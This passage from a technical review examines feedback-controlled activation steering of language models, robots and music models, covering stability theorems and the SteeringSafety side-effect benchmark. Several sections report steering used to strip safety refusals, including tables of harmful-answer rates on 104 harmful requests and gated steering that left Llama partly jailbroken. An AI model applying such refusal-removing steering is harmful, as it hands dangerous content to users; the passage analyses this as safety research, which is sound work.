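CLABS kept perplexity close to the unsteered level, while steering every token nearly doubled it. But part of this advantage may come from steering less often. The reported steering rates are for the toxicity and emotion prompts. Ordinary instructions lead to less toxic text, so gates calibrated on toxic prompts would probably steer fewer than half the tokens on ordinary instructions, whereas a coin flip steers half the tokens in any text. It is useful for a gate to leave harmless text alone, but that doesn't show how well it chooses which tokens to steer when the number is fixed.

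A smaller experiment gives a cleaner comparison because it measured toxicity and fluency on the same kind of prompts used for calibration. With half the tokens steered, a constant steering probability lowered Gemma's toxicity score by 0.12, responding only to the current error lowered it by 0.21, and the full CLABS rule lowered it by 0.24. Perplexity was 9.8, 8.9 and 8.6 respectively, against 8.4 without steering. So about three quarters of the improvement over a constant probability came from responding to the current error, and the rest came from memory. The margins of error are 0.02 and there were only three runs, so the contribution of memory is plausible but not firmly established.

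Memory doesn't help with following instructions. CFP's win rates equalled or slightly exceeded those of CLABS at every budget in the toxicity test on Gemma, and the differences were well within the margins of error. CLABS is easiest to justify at tight budgets, where its lead in changing behaviour was clearest. At larger budgets, a developer can use CFP and set one threshold instead of four controller settings and a bias.

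Good timing can't make up for steering that conflicts with the task. In the tests that steered Gemma toward fear, both judges preferred the unsteered answers to those from CFP and CLABS at half budget, whose win rates were between 44.6% and 46.9%. The tests used base models, which are not trained as chat assistants, and did not cover refusal.

### Is CFP already feedback?

Eshraghi and colleagues call only CLABS "closed-loop", and their stability proof, which assumes a linear response to steering, covers only that gate. But their calibration procedure implies that CFP is part of a loop too. They calibrate every gate with steering on, because a threshold chosen on unsteered text would make the alignment-sensitive gates use less than their budget. That can happen only if steering earlier tokens raises the readings on later ones, so that fewer tokens fall below the threshold. CFP is therefore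 also a feedback controller, of the on-off type rather than the proportional-integral type used in CLABS.

This feedback is limited, though, because both gates measure activations at the layer they steer, just before the push. A push can therefore affect later measurements only by changing a word. In the toxicity and emotion tests, the sampler ran at a temperature of 0.1 and picked the most likely word nearly every time, so a push had to be strong enough to change the most likely word before either controller could detect any effect.

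By the same test, the uncertainty gates are also closed loop, and their feedback is tighter. They measure how spread out the model's next-word probabilities were at the previous step. Any steering at that step had already passed through the upper layers, so it changes the measurement even when the chosen word stays the same. The gates still did worse than CFP, which has a looser loop, because uncertainty is a poor indicator of toxicity or fear.

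### Going back to fix the last few words

A gate may detect that an answer has gone wrong only after the model has written the error. If the model has already written "The capital of the United States is Paris", steering the next word leaves the false statement in place, and the text that follows may support it. Cheng and colleagues' method, Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), can therefore delete text the model has already written.

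After each token, FASB averages the estimates of probes on 24 attention heads into a probability $d$ that the answer has deviated from the truth. If $d$ exceeds a threshold, usually 0.4 or 0.5, FASB deletes the last ten tokens and has the model regenerate them while pushing each head along its probe's direction with strength $\alpha d$. For example, with $\alpha = 60$, $d = 0.5$ gives a strength of 30.

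FASB makes this decision once. After backtracking, it steers the rest of the answer at the same strength without checking again, so it can't detect whether the second attempt also goes wrong. All the measurements it uses come from unsteered text, so no intervention influences a later one. FASB is therefore not closed loop, although it is conditional and reads the model's own answer.

The table gives the combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, for Llama 2 7B Chat.

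| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Constant push on the same kind of heads (ITI) | 76.1 |
| FASB, deciding from the question alone | 72.6 |
| FASB, checking the answer but not backtracking | 62.1 |
| FASB, going back ten tokens | 80.6 |
| FASB, going back to the start of the answer | 81.6 |
| FASB, checking the finished answer and rewriting it | 82.0 |

Steering based on the answer scored eight points higher than steering based on the question, but only with backtracking. Without backtracking, it scored lower than the unsteered model, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering after an error is detected comes too late.

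The fall itself is doubtful, because with the threshold at 0.9 FASB should hardly ever steer and should score about the same as the unsteered model. Instead it scored 54.9%, and 84% of its answers were informative, compared with 99.5% for the unsteered model. The unsteered score therefore probably comes from a different set-up. If 54.9% is the fairer baseline, late steering helps a little instead of doing harm, and backtracking gains 26 points instead of 14. The 18-point gap between FASB with and without backtracking is the same whichever baseline is used.

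Selecting which answers to steer helped less than the design suggests. With a threshold of zero, FASB flags every answer at its first check, goes back to the beginning and steers throughout. This scored 78.2%, only 2.4 points below the best threshold. Scaling the strength by $d$ helped on multiple-choice questions but not on written answers, where a fixed strength for flagged answers scored 82.1%.

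Backtracking generates ten extra tokens for each flagged answer, or a fifth more for an answer of 50 tokens. Checking the finished answer and rewriting it roughly doubles the number of tokens generated for flagged answers. With backtracking, any of the last ten tokens may still be deleted, so a chatbot that displays its answer as it writes would have to delay showing those tokens or let the user watch them disappear.

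### Robots, where the result has a ruler

All these controllers infer behaviour from activations, but a robot's behaviour can be measured directly. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* introduces CTRL-STEER, which steers ten neurons in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. To make the arm move faster, a PID controller compares its measured speed with a target of 30 cm per second at each time step and adjusts the steering strength accordingly. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, is rewarded for both speed and finishing the task. At run time, its input is the neurons' activations instead of the measured speed.

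The table averages results over the four groups of simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark.

| Steering | Average speed (cm/s) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 71.4 |
| Fixed strength of 5 | 14.4 | 71.6 |
| Fixed strength of 10 | 14.1 | 57.9 |
| Fixed strength of 20 | 12.3 | 1.9 |
| PID | 14.3 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.2 | 76.1 |

Strong constant steering ruined the robot's task performance. Both feedback controllers avoided this, but they hardly changed the speed, which stayed at less than half the target. Weak constant steering did about as well as PID. The results for raising the arm were similar. A fixed strength of 10 completed 71.3% of tasks and PID completed 71.0%, and with PID the average height stayed within half a centimetre of the unsteered height in every group. The reinforcement learning controller had a higher completion rate, but it was trained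 separately on each task with success as part of its reward, so that rate is little evidence about steering speed.

Tests on another set of tasks, BridgeData V2, support feedback more strongly. PID raised the average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm per second and the completion rate from 40% to 46%. The learned controller reached 21.4 cm per second and 49%. A fixed strength of 20 raised the speed to 25.2 cm per second, but the arm completed only 15% of the tasks.

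Even in robotics, "closed-loop" steering can work without measuring the physical result. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) adapts Activation-LQR to robot models that also predict future camera images. Its feedback runs from layer to layer on the model's activations, and the controller has no setpoint for the arm's position. By contrast, the controller in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) receives each robot's position and velocity. It also limits the size of its edits, but according to the paper, these limits do not guarantee stability.

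### Music, where the ruler goes unused

Symbolic music falls between robotics and prose in how directly software can measure the output. The model writes notes as numbers, so software can read the pitch from them. *SMITIN* (Koo and Wichern, 2024) steered a model that generates audio while monitoring a probe, to avoid steering so strongly that the music lost coherence. Prokopiou and colleagues later built a PID controller for a symbolic model, but it too reads the model's internal features. They measured pitch only afterwards, to evaluate the result.

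Their method steers through a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the 128 largest of 4,096 features. A weak push has no effect because its features don't reach the top 128, so gradually increasing the steering changes nothing at first and then causes a sudden jump. The controller therefore measures the features themselves, comparing the average size of the 32 that matter most with a slowly rising setpoint. While the push isn't getting through, the integral term accumulates the error and strengthens the push until it does. Proportional control alone settled at an average strength of 0.66, which was too weak. Adding the integral term raised this to 1.14.

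The controller worked well for raising pitch. It raised the average from 68.8 to 72.7 semitones with an average strength of 1.15, while a constant strength of 3 reached 72.3 and disturbed the music slightly more. The controller did worse at lengthening notes. It lengthened them from 8.0 to 18.9 time units, against 22.2 with the constant strength, and the quality of the music suffered about three times as much. At the same average strength, constant steering kept 91.3% of notes in a consistent scale and the controller only 84.7%, so the harm came from varying the strength during the piece. The controller could not detect this harm because the features it monitored were on target.

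Some properties of text are as easy to measure as pitch. Software can count an answer's words, identify its language or estimate its reading level, so a controller for any of these could measure the text itself. Toxicity is harder to measure, but the classifiers that researchers use to score finished answers could also run every sentence or so, though this would slow generation. No comparable tool exists for truthfulness or harmfulness, so a controller for either must rely on activations. Such a controller reports no error once the feature strength reaches its setpoint, whatever the model has written. With the robot arm, by contrast, a speed measurement can show that the arm is moving at 14 cm per second when it was told to move at 30.

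## Stability: what the theorems show and what they assume

A controller that reacts too strongly to its own last correction can oscillate around its setpoint instead of settling there. PID Steering, Activation-LQR and CLABS all present theorems about whether their controllers settle and how close to the target they get. The theorems describe simplified versions of a language model, so their value depends on how closely those versions match the real model.

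### Six terms

- A loop is *stable* if the effect of a temporary upset dies away. If each step halves the error, an error of 1 becomes 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If each step multiplies it by −1.2, it becomes −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, and the loop is unstable.
- *Input-to-state stability* allows for disturbances that never stop. The error must end up within a limit that depends on the size of the disturbance. If each step halves the error and a disturbance then adds at most 1, the error eventually stays within 2.
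- *Steady-state error*, as in the heated house, remains once the loop has settled. In the same loop, a constant disturbance of 1 leaves an error of exactly 2.
- *Overshoot* is movement past the setpoint before settling. A reading that climbs to 12 on its way to a setpoint of 10 overshoots by 2.
- *Saturation* means that the controller has reached its limit. If a rule calculates a steering probability of 1.4, the gate can still only steer with probability 1.
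- *Integral wind-up* happens when the integral term keeps accumulating errors during saturation. If a room stays 5 degrees too cold for ten hours with the furnace at full power, the term reaches 50 degree-hours. The room then has to be 2 degrees too warm for 25 hours to cancel it.

### Why a constant push cannot start a feedback oscillation

Suppose a reading keeps 60% of its value from one token to the next, and a constant push adds one unit each time. Starting from 0, the reading goes to 1, 1.6 and 1.96, and approaches 2.5 in smaller and smaller steps. The push does not depend on the reading, so it cannot make the reading oscillate.

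Now suppose a gate pushes only when the reading is below 1. The first readings are 0, 1, 0.6, 1.36, 0.82, 1.49 and 0.89, and they settle into alternating between about 0.94 and 1.56. Nothing outside the loop is changing, so the swings come from the gate responding to the effects of its own pushes.

Constant steering doesn't add a feedback loop, but it can still make a model behave erratically by disturbing the loop the model already has, in which the words it writes become part of its input. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, sometimes interrupted its steered answers and returned to the question.

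The same reasoning applies to PID-AcT at inference, since it adds stored vectors regardless of the prompt. The stability theorems for PID Steering are about how those vectors are constructed.

### PID Steering: cancelling a disturbance

Nguyen and colleagues analyse the average gap $g_k$ between wanted and unwanted training examples at layer $k$. They approximate each layer as linear near the wanted examples, which gives

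$$g_{k+1} = A_k\,(g_k - u_k) + w_k$$

Here $A_k$ is the layer's average Jacobian, $u_k$ is the push and $w_k$ is a disturbance that arises because the examples differ. Suppose two pairs of examples have gaps of 1 and 3, and a layer multiplies the first gap by 1 and the second by 2. The average gap is 2 and the average multiplier is 1.5, so multiplying them gives a new gap of 3. The true average of the new gaps, 1 and 6, is 3.5, so the disturbance is 0.5.

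The theorems treat the disturbance $w_k$ as external, but pushes at earlier layers affect it. For example, if the next layer has the same two multipliers, its disturbance is 1.25 without steering and 0.75 after a push of 2 at the first layer.

With proportional control, $u_k = K_p g_k$. If the gap is a single number and $A$ and $w$ are constant, it settles at

$$\frac{w}{1 - A(1-K_p)}$$

This is zero only if the disturbance is zero. Even $K_p = 1$, which closes the whole gap at each layer, leaves a gap of $w$, because the disturbance arrives after the push. Nguyen and colleagues prove input-to-state stability when $M\,|1-K_p| < 1$, where $M$ is the largest factor by which any layer can multiply a change in its input. If $M$ is 2, for example, $K_p$ must lie between 0.5 and 1.5.

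Integral action can cancel the *matched* part of the disturbance, meaning the part that a change in the layer's input could also have produced. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two numbers and erases the second, and the disturbance adds $(1, 1)$ to the layer's output. Subtracting $(0.5, 0)$ from the input cancels the disturbance to the first number, but no change to the input can affect the second.

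Even the matched part does not disappear completely unless $A$ and $w$ settle to constant values. In the scalar case with $A = 1$, a disturbance that grows by 0.05 per layer leaves a gap of 0.5 when the integral gain is 0.1. Trained layers have different weights, so there is no particular reason to expect $A$ and $w$ to settle.

The published proof that the proportional-integral loop is stable contains a sign error. Nguyen and colleagues replace the matrices with their sizes and study a simpler system that is meant to bound the error:

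$$H = \begin{pmatrix} q & Mh \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $q$ is an upper limit on the size of $A_k(1-K_p)$ and $h$ is the integral gain. The bound shrinks only if both roots of the matrix's characteristic polynomial have magnitude below 1. The paper gives this polynomial as $\lambda^2 - (q+1)\lambda + (q + Mh)$, but the last term should be $q - Mh$. With that correction, one root is above 1 for every positive integral gain, so the bound grows from layer to layer and can't be used to prove stability.

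The theorem's condition, $q + Mh < 1$, does not guarantee stability without a further premise. Suppose every layer halves the error and reverses its direction, so that $A = -0.5$, and both gains are 0.5. Then $q + Mh = 0.5$, which satisfies the condition, but the integral term pushes in the wrong direction and the error grows by about 18% per layer.

In the scalar case with a constant positive $A$, the condition does guarantee stability. Real models are probably closer to this case, since the residual stream carries each activation forward and layers only add to it. Nguyen and colleagues assume in their analysis of overshoot that layers preserve the initial gap's direction. They cite Vu and Nguyen's observation that, without steering, the gaps at different layers point in broadly similar directions.

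The derivative term is meant to limit overshoot. In the earlier one-number example, with $K_p = 0.5$ and a strong integral gain of 0.4, the gap falls from 2 past zero to −1.62. Adding a derivative gain of 0.3 reduces the overshoot to 1.36. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the first overshoot, measured along the direction of the initial gap, is no larger with the derivative term than without it. They expect later overshoots to be smaller but have not proved this. A companion theorem shows that some positive derivative gain preserves stability, but it assumes the proportional-integral loop is already stable.

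The loop also needs layers to converge, and a model has only a few dozen. With an integral gain of 0.4 and no derivative term, the swings in the example shrink by about 5% per layer, so about a fifth of the swing is left after 30 layers. A guarantee of convergence in the limit therefore does not ensure a small gap at the last layer unless the loop also settles quickly.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the theory applies. The first is the pattern of plateau, overshoot and damping they saw in two models. However, their plots track only the part of the gap that lies along its initial direction. If the gap moved from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, the plot would show zero even though the gap was as large as before.

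The other evidence comes from varying the gains. In Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. High integral gains gave worse results when the proportional gain was small, and a little derivative action prevented this. That pattern matches the theory, although we can't tell from a toxicity score whether the gap itself oscillated. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that analysing one gain at a time may miss better settings, and suggest numerical methods for finding them.

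### Activation-LQR: a bound on the tracking error

Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound that applies at every layer, which suits a short run of layers better than a result about the limit. It concerns the deviation $\delta_k$ between the steered activation and a reference path. For a single number with the same constants at each layer, the bound becomes

$$|\delta_{k+1}| \le r\,|\delta_k| + \tfrac12 L\,\delta_k^2 + \varepsilon$$

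The factor $r$ is the share of a deviation that remains after one layer and its correction. The loop contracts if $r$ is below 1. The constant $L$ bounds the error in the layer's linear approximation, and this error grows with the square of the deviation. The last term, $\varepsilon$, arises because the reference path consists of average activations, and a layer does not turn one average exactly into the next.

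With $r = 0.7$, $L = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a deviation of 1 at one layer is bounded by 0.9 at the next, and the bound eventually settles at about 0.38. If the deviation starts at 4, the bound rises to 4.5 and then 5.3. The bound grows from any starting point above about 2.6, because the error in the linear approximation is then too large for the contraction to offset. If $r$ were above 1, the bound would grow from any starting point.

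The theorem shows how large the error can be for given amounts of contraction and linearisation error, both of which a developer has to measure. It doesn't prove that the layers of a real model contract enough.

The theorem also describes a different controller from the one Skifstad and colleagues use for steering. Its correction, $-K_k\delta_k$, responds to the deviation in every direction, while the deployed rule measures only the feature strength along $v_k$. Suppose the deviation has two components, each layer multiplies both by 1.1, and the gain is 0.6 in each direction. The theorem's controller would roughly halve both components at every layer. A controller that measures only the first would leave the second growing by 10% per layer, or about seventeenfold over 30 layers. In a real model, later layers could turn part of that unmeasured deviation into an error in feature strength.

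The result for feature strength also assumes that the reference path has the target feature strength at every layer. But the deployed controller linearises around the average wanted activations, whose feature strength may not equal the setpoint $\lambda\mu_k$. Raising $\lambda$ to steer more strongly can move the target further from the region where the controller linearises.

In reply to doubts about linearity, Skifstad and colleagues compared the bound with ten runs of Gemma 2 2B, and it held at every layer. They estimated $L$ from the largest linearisation error in sampled runs, so a new prompt with a larger error could break the bound. They note that statistical methods can give a safer estimate. The runs used a controller that followed the full reference path, as the theorem assumes, so they test the theorem more directly than they test the deployed rule.

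Skifstad and colleagues list sensitivity to $\lambda$ and to the weights $Q$ and $R$ as one of the method's limits, and they tune all three by experiment. The theorem can guide that tuning only after someone computes the contraction that each setting produces.

### CLABS: a response of constant size

The analysis of CLABS concerns the token axis. Eshraghi and colleagues assume that the reading $s_t$ follows

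$$s_{t+1} = \varphi s_t + (1-\varphi)s_0 + c\,m_t + \eta_t$$

Without steering, readings average $s_0$. The persistence $\varphi$ is the share of a reading's deviation from $s_0$ that carries over to the next token. A push ($m_t = 1$) raises the next reading by $c$, and $\eta_t$ is random variation that averages zero. The theorems also assume that the calculated steering probability stays between 0 and 1 without clipping.

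Under these assumptions, the loop is stable if

$$0 \le \varphi - c\kappa_p < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 \le c\kappa_i < \frac{(2-\rho)(1+\varphi-c\kappa_p)}{\rho}$$

The condition on the left prevents the proportional term from reversing the error's sign. The other limits the integral gain, with a higher limit when the memory is longer (a smaller $\rho$). The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since some loops that reverse the error's sign also settle. When they hold, the average error converges to

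$$e_{\text{ss}} = \frac{(1-\varphi)(s^*-s_0) - c\,p_0}{1-\varphi+c(\kappa_p+\kappa_i)}$$

If $\varphi = 0.6$, $c = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.2$, the bias is $p_0 = 0.3$, and the setpoint is one standard deviation above the unsteered average, then the numerator is $0.4 - 0.15 = 0.25$. With $\kappa_p = 0.4$ and no integral action, the denominator is 0.6 and the offset is 0.417. With $\kappa_i = 0.4$, the denominator is 0.8 and the offset falls to 0.3125.

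| Rule | Average offset | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|
| Bias only | 0.625 | 30% |
| Bias and proportional term | 0.417 | 47% |
| Bias, proportional and integral terms | 0.3125 | 55% |

Reaching the setpoint would require steering 80% of tokens. CLABS cannot hold that rate with zero error, because both feedback terms would then be zero and the steering probability would fall back to 30%. A true integral term could maintain the extra steering, but CLABS's leaky one eventually equals the current error. The leaky term is much less prone to wind-up, however, because only 11% of the stored average remains ten tokens after new errors stop.

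The last column of the table matters for interpreting the experiments because, in this model, the average reading depends only on how many tokens the gate steers, not on which ones. If calibration lowered the bias to keep the steering rate at 47%, the offset would return to 0.417 despite the integral term. The model therefore predicts that, at a fixed steering rate, CLABS has no average benefit over choosing tokens by coin flip.

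Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that their offset result does not predict which gate will do best at a matched budget. They attribute the measured advantage of CFP and CLABS to pushes having more effect at some tokens than at others. That is plausible, but it contradicts the stability theorem's assumption that $c$ is constant. Under that assumption, timing doesn't affect the average, so the theorem does not account for the effect of timing seen in the experiments.

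The improvement in the offset is also small compared with the variation between tokens. If unsteered readings have a standard deviation of 1, integral action moves the average reading in the example by only 0.1, while individual readings still vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.9.

### When the probability reaches its limits

In the worked example, the stability condition permits an integral gain of up to 25.2. With a gain of 25, a running average error of 0.03 would raise the steering probability from 0.3 to 1. Ordinary fluctuations are far larger, so the probability would keep hitting its limits. The theorem doesn't apply when that happens, so the fact that the condition permits a high gain is not a reason to use one.

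The published settings have a milder form of the same problem. With $\kappa_p = 1$, the probability goes from 0 to 1 as the reading changes by one standard deviation. If readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no interval of that width contains more than about 38% of them. CLABS would then be saturated on more than 60% of tokens and act mostly as an on-off gate, which may help explain why its results were often close to CFP's. Calibration keeps the average probability at the budget but doesn't prevent the probability for individual tokens from reaching 0 or 1.

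Because the gate saturates, it can push at most once per token, whatever its gains. If $\varphi$ is below 1, the effect of each push also fades, so the readings cannot grow without limit. In the worked example, steering can raise the average reading by at most 1.25 for any choice of gains. A poorly tuned CLABS gate would still switch on and off too readily.

The assumption of a linear response is harder to defend. A push can affect later readings only if it changes a word, so the response to one push is often zero and occasionally large. A constant $c$ can still describe the average response if the chance of changing a word stays roughly the same throughout an answer. Eshraghi and colleagues also rescale and clamp activations after each push, which makes the response less constant by limiting how far some activations can move.

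A changed word may also take several tokens to influence the text, and delay makes feedback less stable. With $\varphi = 0.6$ and proportional control alone, the linear loop is stable when $c\kappa_p$ is below 1.6. If each push took one token longer to affect the reading, the limit would fall to 1.

Checking the stability condition requires estimates of $\varphi$ and $c$. At the published gains, the condition reduces to $c \le \varphi$, so a push must not raise the next reading by more than $\varphi$ standard deviations, where $\varphi$ is the persistence. The analysis treats both constants as given, but they could differ between a recipe and an argument, and estimates from one set of prompts might not hold for another. Eshraghi and colleagues describe their theorem as a certificate for the linear approximation and make no worst-case claim about the full model.

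### On target without the intended behaviour

Even if every premise held, these theorems would guarantee only the behaviour of a measured signal. Skifstad and colleagues illustrate this limit in a test that used steering to override refusal. They gave five chat models 104 harmful requests, counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and used a separate classifier to judge whether the answers were harmful. The standard version of Activation-LQR steers only the final token's activation in each pass, while a variant steers every token's.

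| Model | Refusals, no steering (%) | Refusals, final token steered (%) | Harmful answers, final token steered (%) | Harmful answers, all tokens steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.1 | 0 | 85.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.1 | 0 | 69.2 | 97.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.7 | 0 | 71.2 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 0 | 85.6 | 91.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 0 | 14.4 | 76.9 |

Steering the final token removed every detectable refusal in all five models, but Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to only 15 of the 104 requests. For the rest, it neither refused nor did what the user asked, which Skifstad and colleagues call benign non-refusal. They suggest that models represent "not refusing" and "complying" in related but different ways, at least in the final token's activation.

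Setpoint-PID, which tracks the same signal with a different controller, also eliminated Gemma's refusals and produced harmful answers to only 17 requests. This suggests that the main problem was the signal or where the controllers steered, rather than how accurately they tracked the signal. Steering every token with the same stored gains and setpoint rule raised the number of requests with harmful answers to 80. These results come from a single deterministic run per model, but the difference in Gemma is too large to come from a few unusual prompts.

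The same gap could mislead a developer who uses feedback to make a model safer. On computer code, Gemma's activations satisfied the Spanish probes, but its output was mostly not Spanish. Raising the controller's gain would not have helped, because the controller had no error left to correct.

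## Side effects compared: gated against ungated steering

Most results so far come from each method's designers, who also chose which side effects to look for. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, is broader. It compares the same steering methods with and without a CAST-style gate and checks many behaviours that the steering was not meant to change.

### What the benchmark measures

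The benchmark groups 18 datasets into nine "perspectives": refusal, implicit bias, explicit bias, intrinsic hallucination, extrinsic hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgment. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict text in the prompt, while extrinsic ones are invented facts. Social behaviours include sycophancy and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Normative judgment covers moral dilemmas and political opinions.

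Siu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to remove refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. They used five methods:

- DIM ablates the difference-in-means direction at every layer.
- ACE uses the same kind of direction at one layer, but moves the feature strength to its average on examples without the behaviour instead of to zero.
- CAA (Contrastive Activation Addition) adds a difference-in-means vector made from multiple-choice prompts, at the tokens after the user's instruction.
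- PCA adds the main axis of variation among the examples, at every token.
- LAT adds a similar axis, computed from differences between randomly paired examples, at several layers.

DIM is therefore closed loop from layer to layer, while CAA, PCA and LAT are open loop. A gate can be added to any of the four methods.

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. If $y_d$ is the unsteered score on dataset $d$, as a fraction of 1, and $P_{\text{main}}$ is the set of datasets for the target behaviour, then

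$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|P_{\text{main}}|}\sum_{d \in P_{\text{main}}} \frac{y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d}{1 - y_d}$$

Raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5 because it closes half the remaining gap to 1, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as 0.125.

Entanglement is the typical size of the changes on all the other datasets, $P_{\text{ood}}$:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{ood}}|}\sum_{d \in P_{\text{ood}}} \big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

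Squaring gives large changes extra weight. A 20-point change on one of four datasets, with no change on the others, gives an entanglement of 10, the same as a 10-point change on all four. Squaring also removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a decline of the same size.

### A limit, no limit or a gate

For each method, the team searched a range of layers and strengths and kept the combination that worked best on validation prompts. They did this in three settings. *Standard* applies the KL-divergence limit described earlier, measured on Alpaca's everyday instructions. *NoKL* has no limit. *Conditional* also has no limit, but steers the model only when a CAST-style gate is triggered. The gate's condition vector is one of the candidate steering vectors, whereas CAST builds a separate one, so the results apply to CAST's kind of gate, not the full method.

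When the target was refusal, the gate matched NoKL's effectiveness, with entanglement close to Standard's. The source of the gain can be seen in Llama's validation scores, which are the percentage of harmful requests the steered model answered.

| Method | Standard | NoKL | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 79.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| ACE | 64.5 | 64.5 | 63.9 |
| LAT | 1.2 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| PCA | 6.6 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
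| CAA | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The limit ruled out every setting at which LAT and PCA worked well, and the gate made those settings usable. For DIM, ACE and CAA, the search chose the same layer and strength with or without the limit. Across the three models, it did so in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The gate's advantage in effectiveness over Standard therefore comes from a few combinations where the limit greatly reduced effectiveness.

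On hallucination, the Conditional setting was usually the most effective and added only minor entanglement, but some of its gates were barely selective. Gemma's gates for extrinsic hallucination had calibration F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.78, while a gate that fired on every prompt would score about 0.67 on equal numbers of target and ordinary prompts. The results with these gates are closer to those of always-on steering without a limit than the name "conditional" suggests.

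On bias, the gate fired too often and Conditional underperformed. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between bias prompts and the Alpaca instructions used for calibration. But the gates for implicit bias averaged an F1 score of 0.90 in calibration, at least as high as the averages for the two kinds of hallucination (0.83 and 0.89). Question format may be a better explanation, because the implicit-bias questions and many of the datasets used to measure side effects are multiple-choice, while Alpaca's instructions are mostly open-ended. A gate could pass calibration by detecting the multiple-choice format and then fire on unrelated multiple-choice questions.

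Gating also had less potential benefit for implicit bias. The limit changed the chosen setting in only 1 of the 15 combinations, so removing it barely increased effectiveness.

### Which behaviours change

The table gives entanglement in percentage points, averaged over models and methods. It leaves out political opinions, where neither direction of change counts as better.

| Behaviour affected | When steering refusal | When steering hallucination | When steering bias |
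|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Normative judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | – | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | – | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

(Removing refusal also changed hallucination by 3.2 points, and steering against hallucination changed bias by 2.9.)

Social behaviours changed most overall. Removing refusal had almost entirely harmful effects on them, but its effects on epistemic integrity were mostly beneficial. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were also larger, accounting for 84% of the sum of squared changes. Political opinions moved unpredictably, with steering against hallucination shifting models anywhere from 28% to the left to 25% to the right.

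Reasoning scores hardly changed, but the benchmark uses multiple-choice questions that the model answers in a single token, so it would not show whether steering disrupts a long calculation. A separate test with documents of up to 32,000 tokens found changes of at most 6.1 points (11 of 180 questions), but it was also multiple-choice.

### Side effects a gate leaves in place

A gate changes how often steering is applied, but not its effect when applied. A good gate seldom fires on prompts that need no steering, so it avoids most of the side effects there. On prompts that do need steering, the gate should nearly always fire, so the side effects still occur along with the correction.

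*Steering Externalities* (2026) measures how steering for a harmless purpose, such as producing answers in JSON, affects refusals. Without steering, Gemma 7B refused 85% of harmful Sorry-Bench prompts. Steering toward JSON lowered this to 70%, and steering toward general compliance lowered it to 53%. A gate could limit the JSON steering to users who ask for JSON. But if one of them asks for bomb-making instructions in JSON, the gate correctly turns the steering on, and the model becomes less likely to refuse. Preventing this requires a cleaner steering vector, weaker steering or an additional rule for harmful requests.

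The entanglement score mostly misses side effects on prompts that trigger the gate. It measures changes on datasets about other behaviours, where a gate should usually stay off, so in the Conditional setting it largely reflects false alarms. It doesn't show, for example, whether an answer that needed steering against hallucination also became more sycophantic. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which measures how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others, notes that a side effect can appear only where the affected behaviour could occur. For a gated method, that means testing other behaviours on the prompts that trigger the gate.

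Gating did not prevent every serious side effect, even by the benchmark's own measure. Gated steering against intrinsic hallucination left Llama partly jailbroken, more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgments.

### Why a limit and a gate are alternatives

A strength limit weakens the steering everywhere and a gate applies it less often, but both are meant to keep a model close to its usual behaviour on ordinary prompts.

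Suppose steering every prompt improves the target score by 60 points and changes an unrelated behaviour by 10. If effects are proportional to strength, halving the strength reduces the improvement to 30 points and the side effect to 5. A gate that applies full-strength steering to 95% of target prompts and 10% of others gives an average improvement of 57 points and an average side effect of 1. If the gate fires on 80% of the others, the side effect rises to 8, and a developer who can tolerate only 5 is better off halving the strength without a gate.

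Both approaches use Alpaca to represent ordinary prompts in this benchmark. A gate that never fires on Alpaca leaves the model's predictions there unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero and a push of any size satisfies the limit. The limit therefore doesn't restrain the push when the gate does fire on other prompts. A developer could add a second limit, measured only on prompts that trigger the gate, but the benchmark doesn't test this combination.

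### Refusal in the opposite direction

The refusal experiments in *SteeringSafety* only steer models to stop refusing, so they don't show how often a gate causes over-refusal. This is a major limitation for anyone who wants a safer model.

Siu and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out steering that adds refusals. A refusal vector applied to every prompt makes the model refuse indiscriminately, and the unsteered models already answered fewer than 5% of the harmful test prompts, which left little to improve. Both reasons are sound for always-on steering on those prompts, but the main purpose of a gate like CAST's is to prevent indiscriminate refusal, and jailbreak prompts would have left more room for improvement.

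### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Besides XSTest, researchers test over-refusal with OR-Bench-Hard, which has about 1,000 borderline prompts that safety-trained models often refuse.

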